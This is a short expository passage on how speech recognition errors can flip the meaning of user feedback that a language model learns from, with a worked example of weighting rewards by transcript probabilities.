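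Speech recognition adds errors before the language model reads the reply. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), which extracted more than 170,000 examples from text chats, predicts that conversations with voice assistants will contain even more feedback. But the players in the shape game and the users in these chat datasets typed their messages, so the measured decoding errors do not include speech recognition errors. If a recogniser turns "that's not right" into "that's right", the language model receives a clear sentence with the opposite meaning. It may detect the error if the person then repeats the original request, but not if the conversation ends there.

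A system can keep some of the speech recogniser's uncertainty by using several possible transcripts. Suppose the recogniser gives "that's right" a probability of 0.6 and "that's not right" 0.4, and that approval earns a reward of +1 and a complaint −1. Using only the more likely transcript gives a reward of +1. Weighting both by their probabilities gives 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, so the agent learns much less from a remark that may have been misrecognised.
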